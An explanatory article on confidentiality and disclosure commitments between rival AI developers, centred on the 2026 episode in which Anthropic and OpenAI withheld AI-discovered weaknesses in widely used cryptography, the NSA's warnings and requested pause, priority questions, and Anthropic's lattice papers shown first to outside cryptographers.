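# Secrecy and disclosure agreements between rival AI developers

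## What rival developers promise each other, and why it is difficult

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete for customers, staff and investment. Because they train similar models on similar problems, they sometimes make the same discovery within months or weeks of each other. Suppose two companies find a flaw in the encryption that protects bank transfers. The first to publish gets the credit, and probably some customers, since the finding is evidence of a strong model. But publishing also reveals the flaw to criminals before the banks have replaced the encryption. The banks' customers are protected only while both companies stay silent, and neither company can tell whether the other is about to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, were in a similar position in 2026, when each found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and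 both withheld the details.

A company can make two kinds of promise about a finding. A confidentiality commitment is a promise not to reveal the finding, or not to reveal what another party has told the company. A disclosure commitment is a promise to reveal the finding to named parties or to the public, by a date or when a stated event occurs. The two are often combined, as when all parties agree to stay silent until March and are free to speak afterwards. Such an agreed date is called an embargo. Neither promise binds a third party who makes the same finding without help, an event researchers call independent rediscovery.

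### Four kinds of commitment

Outsiders cannot tell from silence alone why two rival developers are withholding information. The companies may have signed a contract, reached an informal understanding, or each promised a government to stay quiet. They may also have similar reasons for staying quiet without having promised anything. The reason matters once one of them wants to publish, because it determines what promise, if any, publishing would break.

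Either company can sue to enforce a contract. A court can block a planned publication or award damages for one that has already happened, but both remedies fit this situation poorly. A court cannot make a published flaw secret again, and damages compensate the other company only for its own loss, which may be small or hard to prove. The people the flaw exposes usually have no claim under a contract they did not sign. A standard non-disclosure agreement also leaves a gap. It covers information that one party receives from the other but exempts whatever the recipient develops on its own, so two labs that made the same finding separately would both remain free to publish it. To close the gap, they would have to promise silence about their own work, which is a much larger concession and, between competitors, may interest antitrust authorities.

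An informal understanding may amount to no more than a call between two research directors who agree not to publish until March. Courts won't enforce it, at least if the directors have avoided anything a judge could read as a contract. If one company breaks the promise, the other can still retaliate by publishing its own version, keeping its next warning to itself and telling others why. The threat of retaliation is effective between companies that expect to need each other again, but much less so when a single finding is worth more than the relationship. Vagueness is another problem, since the directors may never have settled whether a talk at a closed workshop counts as publishing, or whether the promise still holds when one of them changes jobs.

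In parallel restraint, the companies make no promise to each other. Each stays silent because it judges that publication would help attackers, or because it fears the blame. There is nothing to enforce or breach, so a company that changes its mind faces only public criticism and whatever harm follows. A company may not even know that its rival has the same finding. In the joint statement on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) published, the two companies wrote that their researchers had made the discoveries separately and that they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They mentioned no promise to each other. That fits parallel restraint with a government as intermediary, though it does not exclude a private agreement.

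A promise to a government is different again, because a government can investigate, legislate and withhold contracts, but the strength of the promise depends on its terms. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The commitments concern internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. The threat of legislation is not strong at present either, because Trump opposes a federal law and Congress is at an impasse.

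A developer that breaks its promise therefore faces mostly political consequences. When Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on December 5, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded developers in writing that they had committed in the Accord to act responsibly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him alongside the companies. He was reading the Accord broadly, since the points that Duball describes are about how a company supervises its models, and none of them sets a time for reporting or publishing a discovery. Rivals also cannot enforce a promise of this kind. If one signatory published early, the others could do little except complain to Washington.

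### The five layers of a secret

A promise to keep "the finding" secret is too vague to be useful, because the parts of a finding can become known separately. Each part is useful to different people and helps a competitor in a different way.

| What may stay secret | Who has a use for it | What a rival gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | Users who should prepare; investors | A reason to search, and to go on searching |
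| What the result says | Users who must decide which systems to replace | The target |
| The method | Experts who want to check the claim | The means to repeat the work and perhaps extend it |
| The date of the discovery | Anyone judging who was first, or how long a company stayed silent | A clue to which generation of models was strong enough |
| The model that found it | Customers; officials who oversee AI | A measure of technology the company has not released |

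In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the top layer of information and a little of the one below it. They withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery, and described the models only as unreleased.

Revealing only that a result exists can help a rival, even if the announcement contains no mathematics. In an invented example, Lab B is deciding whether to spend computing time on attacks against twelve encryption methods, eight of an older type and four of a newer one. It gives each method a 2 percent chance of having a flaw that its models could find, and treats these chances as independent. At those odds, the project does not seem worthwhile. Then Lab A, whose models are about as strong, announces that it has found a weakness in one or more of the older methods and gives no details. Lab B had put the chance that at least one of the eight had such a flaw at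 only about 15 percent (1 − 0.98⁸), so its estimate for each older method rises to 0.02 / 0.149, or about 13 percent. To protect users, Lab A then advises those using three particular methods to switch. If Lab B infers that the flaw lies among those three, its estimate for each rises to about 34 percent.

Lab B now knows where to spend its computing time and that persistence is likely to work, though it has learned no mathematics. If it succeeds, it will have the mathematical content and its own method. If Lab A also mentions that the model finished training in August, Lab B can check whether it already has a similarly strong model. The numbers are arbitrary, and the example assumes that the two labs have comparable models. If the discovery depended on a very odd idea, a rival might know for years that the discovery existed and still fail to find it.

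Public warnings about the weaknesses also help people searching for them. When Anthropic and OpenAI reassured the public that the weaknesses do not affect the newest encryption standards, they also told searchers they could rule those standards out. Warning broadly partly solves this problem. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking and codemaking agency, told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance did not state that any of those methods was broken, and that the agency had never approved any of them for such networks. A long list like this prompts users to act while giving searchers less information, but readers cannot tell which item is urgent.

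### Priority

Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Scientists care about it because most of the credit for a result goes to whoever publishes it first, and little goes to someone who did the same work but published a month later. Jobs, prizes and grants depend on that credit, so a researcher who withholds a finding for the public's sake risks harming their own career.

Companies have their own reasons to want credit for a discovery. AI developers sell access to their models, and solving a famous problem advertises a model better than any benchmark score. It also helps to recruit researchers, who like to work where discoveries happen, and to persuade investors that the company is ahead. Investors mattered a good deal in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had issued a prospectus for its initial public offering. A company may sincerely want to protect users and still not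 want its rival to get the credit for a discovery that both made.

A promise of silence is therefore riskiest for the lab that keeps it. If Lab A honours an embargo and Lab B breaks it, Lab B gets credit for being first, and outsiders have no reason to believe Lab A's claim that it already knew. Fear of this outcome is enough to push a lab towards publishing, even if its rival never intended to break the embargo. Whether waiting is still worthwhile depends on how likely the rival or a third party is to disclose the finding first. A lab can reduce the fear by creating evidence of its finding in advance. For example, it can publish a hash commitment (a short code that can later be checked against a document kept secret until then) or place the document in escrow with an outsider who releases it on agreed conditions.

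The withheld date is also relevant here. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings together and gave no order of discovery. They did not present this as a way to avoid a dispute over priority, but it has that effect for now, because nobody outside the companies can tell which was first.

### Pressure to disclose

Competition is only one of the reasons secrecy is hard to maintain. Rivals may publish whether or not they are party to an arrangement, and those outside it, such as a university group or a Chinese developer, have no obligation to the two companies. The companies acknowledged this in December when they noted that American labs are not the only research labs.

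Staff are harder to bind to secrecy than companies. Researchers, security engineers, lawyers and managers will all know about a significant finding, and some of them may come to believe that the public should know too. A dispute inside OpenAI over a different matter shows how internal concerns can become public. The New York Times, in a report that Duball summarises, used company emails to describe how staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models went unheeded for months before a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nothing comparable has emerged about the cryptographic findings. Still, a secrecy agreement between two companies depends on the silence of several hundred people, and no clause in it can resolve their moral objections.

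Rumours about AI capabilities can start without a leak. In late November 2026, speculation spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the open problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A positive answer could undermine much of modern encryption. Others guessed that AI had designed an algorithm for attacking RSA, a widely used encryption method, though Tangermann noted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) that no company had announced one. If a company with a real but smaller finding denies such a rumour, people will study the wording of the denial, and if it says nothing, they will take its silence as confirmation.

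Rumours can cause losses in financial markets. Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which use cryptographic signatures to prove ownership, fell sharply in the days around the official warnings, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. People who lose money this way want an explanation. Anyone who knows the secret could also trade on it, which gives a company another reason to shorten the time when only a few people know.

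Government officials may ask a lab to hold back a method, but they may also make an announcement themselves. The NSA (2026) was the first to tell the public, on December 2, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The companies published their own account three days later. They may well have known the announcement was coming, since they had been consulting officials about timing. But a lab that confides in a government no longer decides alone when the public learns that a result exists.

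Users have the strongest moral claim to be told, because they bear the harm and cannot defend themselves against something they have not heard of. Those who hold a secret can act on it in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, moved up the replacement of vulnerable cryptography in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank has the same interest in moving early but far less information about how soon it needs to act.

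### The cryptography in question

How long users need depends on what they have to replace. Much of the internet's security rests on public-key encryption, in which each recipient has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that recipients can share the public key freely because working out the private key from it would take an impractically large calculation. In RSA, that calculation is factoring the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant but could take billions of years to recover them from the product. The owner of a key pair can also use the private key to create a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Phones use such signatures to recognise genuine software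 updates.

Elliptic-curve methods do the same jobs but rely on a different hard problem. They use a type of curve whose points can be combined by a form of addition. It is easy to add a point to itself a secret number of times, but hard to work out that number from the result. These methods match RSA's security with much shorter keys.

A sufficiently large quantum computer would solve both problems quickly, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist both these machines and ordinary computers. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised the first three standards for it in 2024. Three of the four algorithms NIST initially selected depend on lattices, according to its *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position.

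Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. New mathematics can therefore weaken an old method even without a quantum computer. Fixing such a weakness takes longer than fixing a software bug, which a company can often do in its own code within weeks. Users may have to enlarge the keys or replace the method in every product that contains it, and the NSA warns that some devices may need new hardware. NIST says a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to be fully adopted.

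A secret about such a weakness may have to be kept for years to protect everyone. Some of the harm can begin before anyone breaks the encryption, because adversaries copy encrypted traffic now and store it until they can read it, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". A bank that changes its encryption in 2027 protects the messages it sends afterward, but not those copied in 2026.

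## The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before the public learned of them. Accounts differ on how long before, because the companies have not published the dates. Public disclosure began on Wednesday, December 2, 2026, and within a week outsiders had learned most of what they now know.

### The notices of December 2

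In its press release, the NSA told the people who own, run and supply national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected cryptography already in use. The agency wrote that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

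On the same day, the NSA signed a statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises civilian organisations. The three agencies wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), carried by The Korea Herald, Reuters reported that it could not immediately reconcile this with the press release. Both texts were on the NSA's website, and the agencies did not answer repeated requests for comment.

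The two texts are compatible, but only on a close reading. The NSA was writing for people who must keep secrets for decades. An adversary who copies their traffic today could still do serious damage by reading it in 2035, so even a slow threat gives them reason to act at once. The three agencies were writing for everyone, and most people's card payments will be of little use to a spy in 2035. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also rules out only a threat that is both, so a threat could still be immediate for a few systems or reach many systems later. The NSA also attributed the "significant threat" to the AI discoveries and quantum computers together, which a news report omits if it attributes the threat to the discoveries alone.

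The timing made misreading more likely. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the government meant those papers. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, likewise noted that the agency did not say whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public. The new standards rest largely on lattices, so a reader who thought the NSA was warning about lattices would have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones, and might have put off the migration that the agency wanted.

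Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a statement of support. The full text, available in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, is two sentences long and does not mention AI or any discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore endorsing a warning about their own findings without acknowledging that the findings were theirs. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said more in a post that Tsai quotes. He wrote that his company had been "briefed on something", that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details yet. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reported that the announcement left many observers wondering whether the danger had already arrived.

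Confusion of this kind costs money, though it is hard to say how much. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that people panic when they lack solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major IT upgrade. An organisation that does not know which of its systems are at risk has to treat all of them as urgent, or none. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms. Within hours of the warning, according to a report that Tsai quotes, someone moved 50 bitcoin out of each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year, and into addresses with a more secure format. It is not clear whether the warning prompted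 the transfers.

According to Constantin (2026), the Financial Times named the labs a day later, on December 3, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The NSA had also briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

### What the companies disclosed on December 5

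Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up part of the confusion in a joint statement that Saturday. They confirmed that the government's notices referred to their findings, and wrote that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So no manufacturer had made a mistake that a software update could correct, and anyone might have found the weaknesses years earlier. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them.

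The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI openly declined to publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They also left out, without comment, which cryptographic methods are vulnerable, how severe the weaknesses are, how many there are, how much computing power an attack would need, and whether both companies had found the same weakness. The last omission matters a good deal for relations between them, because if they found the same weakness, either can reveal the other's secret and take the credit by publishing first. If their findings differ, each controls its own secret and can publish without taking priority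 from the other.

The only date the companies gave for the discoveries was "in recent months". An exact date would let outsiders check the companies' claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly", and would help considerably in establishing who found them first. The order of the companies' names doesn't establish this either, because the version on Anthropic's website puts Anthropic first, while the version that Alspach (2026) quotes on the migration plans in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* puts OpenAI first.

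If the companies later publish the dates of their discoveries, outsiders will want evidence that neither lab could have invented afterwards. The government may have some, since officials presumably recorded when each company reported to them. But a company could have reported weeks after its discovery, and officials may keep their records classified for years.

### Summer, October and November

Anonymous sources soon supplied some of the missing dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in Axios on December 6, reported that the matter had been "brewing since summer" in private conversations between the Trump administration and the leading labs, and had stayed secret for months. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had approached the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with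 AI developers. They told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times gave more specific dates the next day. According to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the newspaper's sources described a serious mathematical attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that Anthropic discovered in October and OpenAI "largely replicated" in November. The Times could not determine how severe the weakness was, and one source thought it affected only a weaker version of the method. Asked about the discovery, both companies referred the newspaper to their joint statement. Tangermann (2026), summarising the same report in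 *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, writes that Anthropic had known since "at least October", which would allow for an earlier discovery.

| Reported event | Date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Labs and officials begin private talks | Summer | VandeHei |
| Anthropic finds an elliptic-curve weakness | October, possibly earlier | The New York Times, as summarised by Slashdot and Tangermann |
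| Anthropic's cryptography research enters a "holding pattern" | October | A Reuters source, relayed by Alspach |
| OpenAI largely replicates the result | November | The New York Times, as summarised by Slashdot |
| Google largely halts its cryptography research | November | A Reuters source, relayed by Alspach |

If Anthropic found the weakness in October, the summer conversations must have been about something else, and the simplest explanation is that they were about the models' capability. A lab can see that its models are becoming good at the relevant mathematics well before they break anything, and VandeHei describes progress rather than a finished result. In that case, the secret that "held for months" was at first about how good the models were. The specific weakness had been secret for about two months at most when the NSA made its announcement. The companies wrote of "weaknesses",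 so one of them may have made an earlier discovery that the Times's sources did not mention, or a source may have got a date wrong. But the simplest explanation also fits the companies' claim that they reported promptly.

Much of the secret came out quickly after the NSA confirmed that it existed. The press had the names of the labs after one day and the family of cryptography after five. Only the method and the details that would help someone find it seem to have stayed within the small group that knew them.

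### "Separately found" and "largely replicated"

The Times's account and the joint statement seem to conflict. Replicating a result usually means repeating one you already know about, but the companies wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses. Whether both can be right depends on what OpenAI knew in November.

OpenAI may have known nothing about Anthropic's finding. Its researchers would then have found the same weakness independently a month later, and an official who had seen both reports might naturally call the later one a replication. In that case, both accounts would be accurate.

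Alternatively, OpenAI may have heard that somebody had found a weakness, and perhaps in which kind of cryptography, and gone looking for it. Its researchers would still have done all the mathematics themselves, so the word "separately" would be defensible. But knowing that the search was likely to succeed would have been valuable help.

Another possibility is that OpenAI received Anthropic's result, directly or through officials, and checked it. If so, "separately found" would be misleading about this weakness, though it might still be true of others.

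VandeHei and Alspach both write that the two labs "independently discovered" the weaknesses, but the companies wrote "separately". That word fits more of these possibilities, because two teams can work separately while each knows that the other has succeeded. The first explanation is probably the most likely, since labs with similar models and similar tests should expect to make similar discoveries. However, the evidence is thin, consisting of a carefully worded statement and the memories of people whose names and interests are unknown.

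The word "largely" makes it even harder to say which company was first. If OpenAI reproduced most of Anthropic's result and also found something Anthropic had missed, each company could honestly claim to have been first with part of the work.

### The request to pause

According to VandeHei, the labs' progress "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the labs to pause work in this area. He says it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and build on it.

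Other reporters have described the request and the response differently. The Information reported that OpenAI had halted work on potential breakthroughs in the mathematics behind encryption at the NSA's request, according to Alspach. The Times's sources described a narrower request, according to a summary on Slashdot, in which the agency wanted both labs to confine any further work of this kind to small teams that would keep in close touch with it. That arrangement would let the labs and the agency keep learning about the weakness, including how bad it is, whereas a full pause would stop the labs from learning more. The "holding pattern" that a Reuters source attributed to Anthropic could describe either.

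The NSA responded on December 8 that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The agency could ask for a pause in one small field without slowing AI as a whole, so its response does not contradict VandeHei's report.

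It is also unclear how free the labs were to refuse. One US official told the Times that the NSA doubts the law lets it impose binding limits, though the agency is reportedly considering new rules for such research. Soghoian, however, writes of a shutdown that the NSA has "already imposed". VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Both descriptions of the NSA's role could be fair, because a company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release may feel unable to refuse a request, whatever the law allows.

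### Whether the companies had an agreement

The joint statement contains no promise from either company to the other, and neither VandeHei nor the summaries of the Times report describe one. A private contract could still exist, since companies rarely publish such things, but the known events offer little support for it. A contract would normally specify how long the silence lasts, what ends it and what happens if somebody else publishes first, and the statement includes none of these terms. The companies wrote that they "are not publishing" their methods, which commits them neither to keeping the methods secret nor to disclosing them later. The only deadline they set themselves is for migrating their own systems. If OpenAI published its method, it would break no publicly known promise, although it would anger the NSA.

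Parallel restraint is a better description, but by December 5 the two companies were not acting in isolation, because they had agreed on a common text. Each must have learned at some point that the other also had a finding, but they have not said when. If they knew in October or November, they had weeks to reach an understanding, but if they learned in December, when newspapers were already naming them, they had little left to agree on except the wording.

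The evidence is strongest for coordination through the government. Some of it comes from the companies, which wrote of "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Both reported to the government and reportedly received the same request from the NSA. The NSA also spoke first, and sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

An intermediary like the NSA can solve a problem of trust that rivals find hard to solve alone. Anthropic did not need to trust OpenAI, or sign anything with it, if it believed that the NSA was putting the same pressure on both. But the arrangement depends on the labs still caring what the government thinks, and the uncertainty over who observed the pause suggests that the government's influence may be limited.

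### The case for withholding

The main reason to withhold the method is that replacing cryptography takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Almost everyone else is working to a later date. In March, Google moved its recommended deadline forward to 2029, according to Sabin. American and British authorities aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). An executive order that Trump signed in June requires high-value federal systems to use post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish the rest, according to Matishak and Martin. National security systems face an earlier deadline, January 1, under the NSA's programme, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster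 move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

The two companies that know most about the weaknesses therefore intend to secure their systems about three years before the government's most valuable civilian systems have to be secure. Part of the gap exists because AI labs are young companies that write much of their own software, so they can move faster than a government department with equipment from the 1990s. But until recently the two companies were also planning to take several years, so the findings presumably account for some of the hurry.

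Publishing the method would help anyone who wants to read other people's messages but has not found the weakness. Whitehouse told reporters that there was no current concern about cybercriminals carrying out an attack with AI, and that it would "continue to be the domain of national security". US officials worry mainly that a state such as China could devote enormous computing resources to finding the same weakness, then decrypt data it has stolen over the past 15 years or so. Withholding the method cannot prevent such a search, but it means the state has to do the work itself and may fail.

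It is uncertain how much time this silence gives organisations to migrate. If the Times's dates are right, a second lab needed only about a month. For a rough calculation, suppose that three other groups could make the discovery and that each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that none succeeds between the start of December 2026 and the end of June 2027, when the labs expect to finish migrating, is 0.95²¹, or about 34 percent. The chance that none succeeds by the end of 2030 is less than 0.1 percent. With a monthly chance of only 1 percent, the figures are about 81 and 23 percent. These inputs are guesses, and the real chances would depend on how many groups are trying and how good their models become. But silence is clearly far more useful to an organisation that can migrate in months than to one that needs until 2030.

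### Goldwasser's argument about slowing research

In their joint statement, the companies defended looking for such methods, even though arguments for keeping a method secret can easily become arguments against looking for one. They argued that testing their models early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had argued in Fortune that week, in the companies' paraphrase, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Given the reports of a requested pause, the passage looks like a polite public objection to it. Soghoian agrees, calling it unwise and futile to tell AI labs to stop cryptographic research.

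The argument is strong as far as it goes, but a supporter of the pause could accept everything in the companies' paraphrase and still want to delay the discovery, even if the pause couldn't prevent it. If a hostile state finds the weakness in 2031 instead of 2027, many important systems will have changed their encryption in the meantime. Research at American labs might bring the date forward, because a state could steal the results or take the announcement as a sign that its own search is worthwhile.

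Defenders would probably have wasted any extra years they gained if the labs had not looked for the weaknesses. Before the discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI expected their own migration to take several more years, and federal agencies had until 2035. Because the weaknesses had always existed, a foreign agency could have known about them throughout that time without anyone in the United States realizing it. On balance, it seems better that the labs looked. But the same reasoning is an argument against keeping the secret for long. If adversaries are going to make the discovery anyway, the labs' silence protects people only for a while, and only if they use the time to migrate.

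### Who is able to judge the danger

Most of those people have very little information to act on. The NSA's guidance does contain some practical advice. For example, Matishak and Martin report its suggestion that RSA with larger keys of 3,072 bits may serve as a stopgap where an upgrade is not yet possible. But a hospital with a limited budget still cannot tell whether to start with the encryption on its patient records or with the signatures that its scanners use to check software updates.

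Few people could disclose the weaknesses, and some of them have a stake in the matter. They include researchers at the two labs, officials in Washington and London, and at least some staff at Cloudflare. The NSA has a particular conflict of interest because it protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, and an unrepaired weakness is useful for breaking in. These reports contain no evidence that the agency is exploiting the findings, but outsiders cannot check. The US government has a procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety in such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian considers biased. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, instead of the NSA, to speak for the government.

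A middle course would be to name the vulnerable systems but keep the method secret. The objection that this would tell attackers where to look was stronger before the Times reported on December 7 that the weakness lay in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone searching for the weakness now has that hint, but users still have no official confirmation to use in their planning.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, then publishes it after an agreed delay, so users know that an explanation is coming. Anthropic and OpenAI have told those who can fix the weaknesses but have not said when they will publish them. Their statement gives no date, nor any event that would trigger publication, such as the completion of their own migration.

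## Showing a result to outside experts first: the lattice papers and the cryptographers' review group

Anthropic handled another of its cryptographic discoveries much more openly. On November 16, 2026, it showed outside experts a set of results about lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new post-quantum standards. It published the results two weeks later. They did not endanger any system in use, but in the days before publication many people came to suspect that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet.

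### What the lattice papers showed

Many lattice systems depend on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. An attacker sees a long list of equations with the same secret unknowns, but each equation is slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but it fails here because the errors grow at every step.

Plain LWE needs large keys. Designers shrink them by using structured lattices, in which a few numbers generate all the others by a fixed rule. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use one such type, module lattices. The structure also gives an attacker something to exploit.

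A module lattice consists of structured blocks, each of size n. Anthropic's Claude models found a way to exploit this structure with a quantum computer. With earlier attacks, doubling n roughly squares the attacker's work. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly as n increases. The main independent account of the result is the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of 21 cryptographers.

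A simplified calculation shows how such an algorithm can be both a breakthrough and useless in practice. Suppose the older attacks take 2 to the power n/2 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ n)². The 16 is invented, chosen so that the new attack takes just over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at n = 256, because the group wrote that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of the standards.

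| Block size n | Steps for older attacks | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 512 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁹⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256, where the new attack is much worse than the old ones. It overtakes them only at sizes where none of them could feasibly finish. This fits Anthropic's description of the algorithm as faster only for very large keys, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review. The stronger versions of both standards also keep n at 256 and add more blocks instead, so they do not grow in the way that favours the attack.

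Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out another safeguard in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). He explained that products that use these lattice methods today generally combine them with another method, so an attacker would have to break both.

The papers still matter for the choice of future standards. Anthropic said they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon. But Anthropic reported no improved attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

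### The meeting at MIT

In November, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor and member of the review group, hosted a closed meeting at MIT where researchers discussed Anthropic's work. MIT Technology Review reported this, according to a later *Media Monitor* item from Newsroom America (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), a brief news summary, calls it an invitation-only meeting of the review group itself. The group has not published the date or a list of attendees. Its members wrote only that Anthropic had shared the results with "several of us" on November 16, so some of the 21 members may have learned of them later.

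Aaronson wrote that Anthropic's result had reached "many" cryptographers, including Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, said he had a copy of the paper. None of these three men is a member of the review group.

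The confidentiality terms are not public, but the behaviour of those who knew suggests an embargo. Aaronson wrote that he could not say more on the record, and Kobeissi promised details once Anthropic had published. Either may have signed an agreement or simply agreed to a request. The embargo apparently had no firm end date. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that Anthropic postponed the papers twice, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written report. If he is right, those who knew had to keep quiet for longer than they expected while rumours spread.

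### From November 16 to November 30

The secret seems to have held for about a week. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, written on December 3, Knodel (2026) dated the rumours to the previous ten days, so they began around November 23. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes clues that included vague posts by employees and claims by researchers to have seen the findings.

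The most influential clue came from a blog post by Aaronson, who wrote that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of the algorithms would break cryptosystems already in use. The blogger Zvi (2026), who quotes the post in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading it. Aaronson knew of one real result and also had a general expectation about what AI would do to cryptography. Readers who couldn't tell the two apart could mistake his prediction for inside information.

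On November 26, Nature published a story that Knodel describes as speculation about a potentially devastating breakthrough. The next day, in *Every call* (2026), a satirical account of the phone calls he was getting, Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough, and that it would put no deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard "endless rumors" about more dangerous results, but had no specific information to support them. He took these rumours seriously because earlier ones about the labs had proved correct, and because it would be remarkable luck if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians.

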